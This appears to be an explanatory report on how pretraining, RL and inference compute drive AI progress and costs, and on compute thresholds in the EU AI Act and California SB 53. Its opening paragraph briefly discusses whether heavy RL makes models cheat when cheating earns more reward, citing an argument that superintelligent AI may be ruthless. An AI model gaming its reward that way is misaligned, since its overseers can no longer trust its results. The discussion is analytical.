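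A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested, more optimistically, that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even after a lot of RL. To choose between these views, researchers would have to take models trained from the same base with increasing amounts of RL and compare their behavior on tasks where cheating earns a higher reward. Counting compute or bits can't settle the question.

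### What to expect from each kind of compute

Forecasting progress from Barak's claim also requires knowing how much compute developers will add, where they will add it and how much it will help.

| Main source of gains | Pace of progress | Cost of use | Fields likely to improve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Depends on larger training runs and enough good text | Rises if the model gets larger | Those with plenty of human writing |
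| RL compute | Fast while RL is a small part of training, then limited by the total budget | Changes little if answers stay the same length | Those where a program can check the result |
| Inference compute | Can rise at once if users pay for it, until longer thinking stops helping | Rises with every extra token | Those where longer thinking or repeated attempts help |

In October 2025, Toby Ord concluded from the poor returns to RL in OpenAI's charts that the gains RL could bring with little compute were nearly over. He expected more of the later progress to come from inference, and added compute to bring slower progress than many people had thought. His forecast assumes that better training recipes won't raise the returns to RL much.

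The source of the gains also affects their cost. Suppose a model handles a billion tasks a month at one cent each, or $10 million in total. If its developer improves it by letting it write 30 times as many tokens, the monthly cost rises to $300 million. Suppose instead that the developer gets the same improvement from a $1 billion pretraining run that makes the model 3.2 times larger, the increase the Chinchilla law recommends for ten times the compute. The tasks then cost about 3.2 cents each, or $32 million a month, and the savings cover the cost of the run in less than four months. With only a million tasks a month, writing more tokens would be far cheaper.

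If progress comes from using more computation at inference, a new ability may be available for years only to people who can afford it. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a job therefore needs to include the price of having AI do it. A benchmark score obtained with thousands of dollars of computation may be a poor guide to what an ordinary user will get that year.

As for which fields improve first, Byrnes expects imitation to help most where there are human data and concepts to learn from, and RL to help most where a computer can check the answer. Software debugging has both, because programmers have written a great deal about it and a test can show whether a fix works. There are plenty of human essays on ethics to imitate, but no simple way to check a new one. An invented puzzle may come with a perfect check, though almost no human examples exist. Managing a company for several years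 is hard to learn either way, because records of the decisions are incomplete and the result arrives late.

Byrnes considers it unproven that a checkable reward is enough for a language model to learn an unfamiliar field, though some people expect it to be. In the artificial word problems described earlier, RL helped in a new setting only if pretraining had covered it a little, which supports his caution. AlphaZero needed no human examples, but it had the advantages of a game.

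### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators can use training compute to decide which models need closer supervision. Doing so assumes that training compute is a good enough guide to capability when the law applies. Barak's claim supports that assumption for models of the same period with similar recipes, but the law also has to cover models with very different recipes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

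Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. They can use benchmark results or scaling laws to argue that a model is not among the most capable, but the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that the obligations continue during the review. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

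California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 1 January 2026, apart from some provisions that start in 2027. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires developers of such models to publish a transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

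| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning and RL | Count towards the total | Count towards the total; the statute names both |
| Generated training data | Counts unless the data are public | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Compute during use | Does not count | Does not count |
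| Capable models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Outside the definition of a frontier model |

The Commission's method of counting training compute suits RL fairly well. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, the compute for failed RL attempts should count too. The compute used to train a separate reward model does not. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so an honest estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

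It also matters who does the later training. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of RL. The total under EU rules is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. If company B adds the same RL to A's model instead, it uses only 30% as much compute as the original training. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it uses more than a third. A's own model remains below the threshold, so neither company may have to treat the finished model as a systemic risk. But the one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could decide a particular case differently.

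With ten times as much compute at each stage, the finished model would cross California's threshold, because the count includes the original run and any RL a developer applies to an earlier model. It is less clear whether B would be a "frontier developer", because that depends on how much computing power B itself "has used, or intends to use".

These rules also miss capability that comes from outside the model's own training run. A student model trained with 10^24 FLOP stays well below the EU threshold even if its teacher was trained with 10^26. A model just below either threshold stays there however much compute it uses to answer questions. Better methods also reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute has fallen threefold each year since 2023, a developer in 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it has fallen sixfold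 each year, the developer would need less than 5 × 10^22, which is below even the threshold for a general-purpose model.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are used to choose which models to examine more closely, not to measure how dangerous each one is. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion at present. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when no capability test is possible. In the EU, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold can argue for an exemption. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem, and regulators can find them only by also looking at capabilities.

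Compute thresholds also need regular updates. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite requests from experts and governments. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates to 27 July. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.
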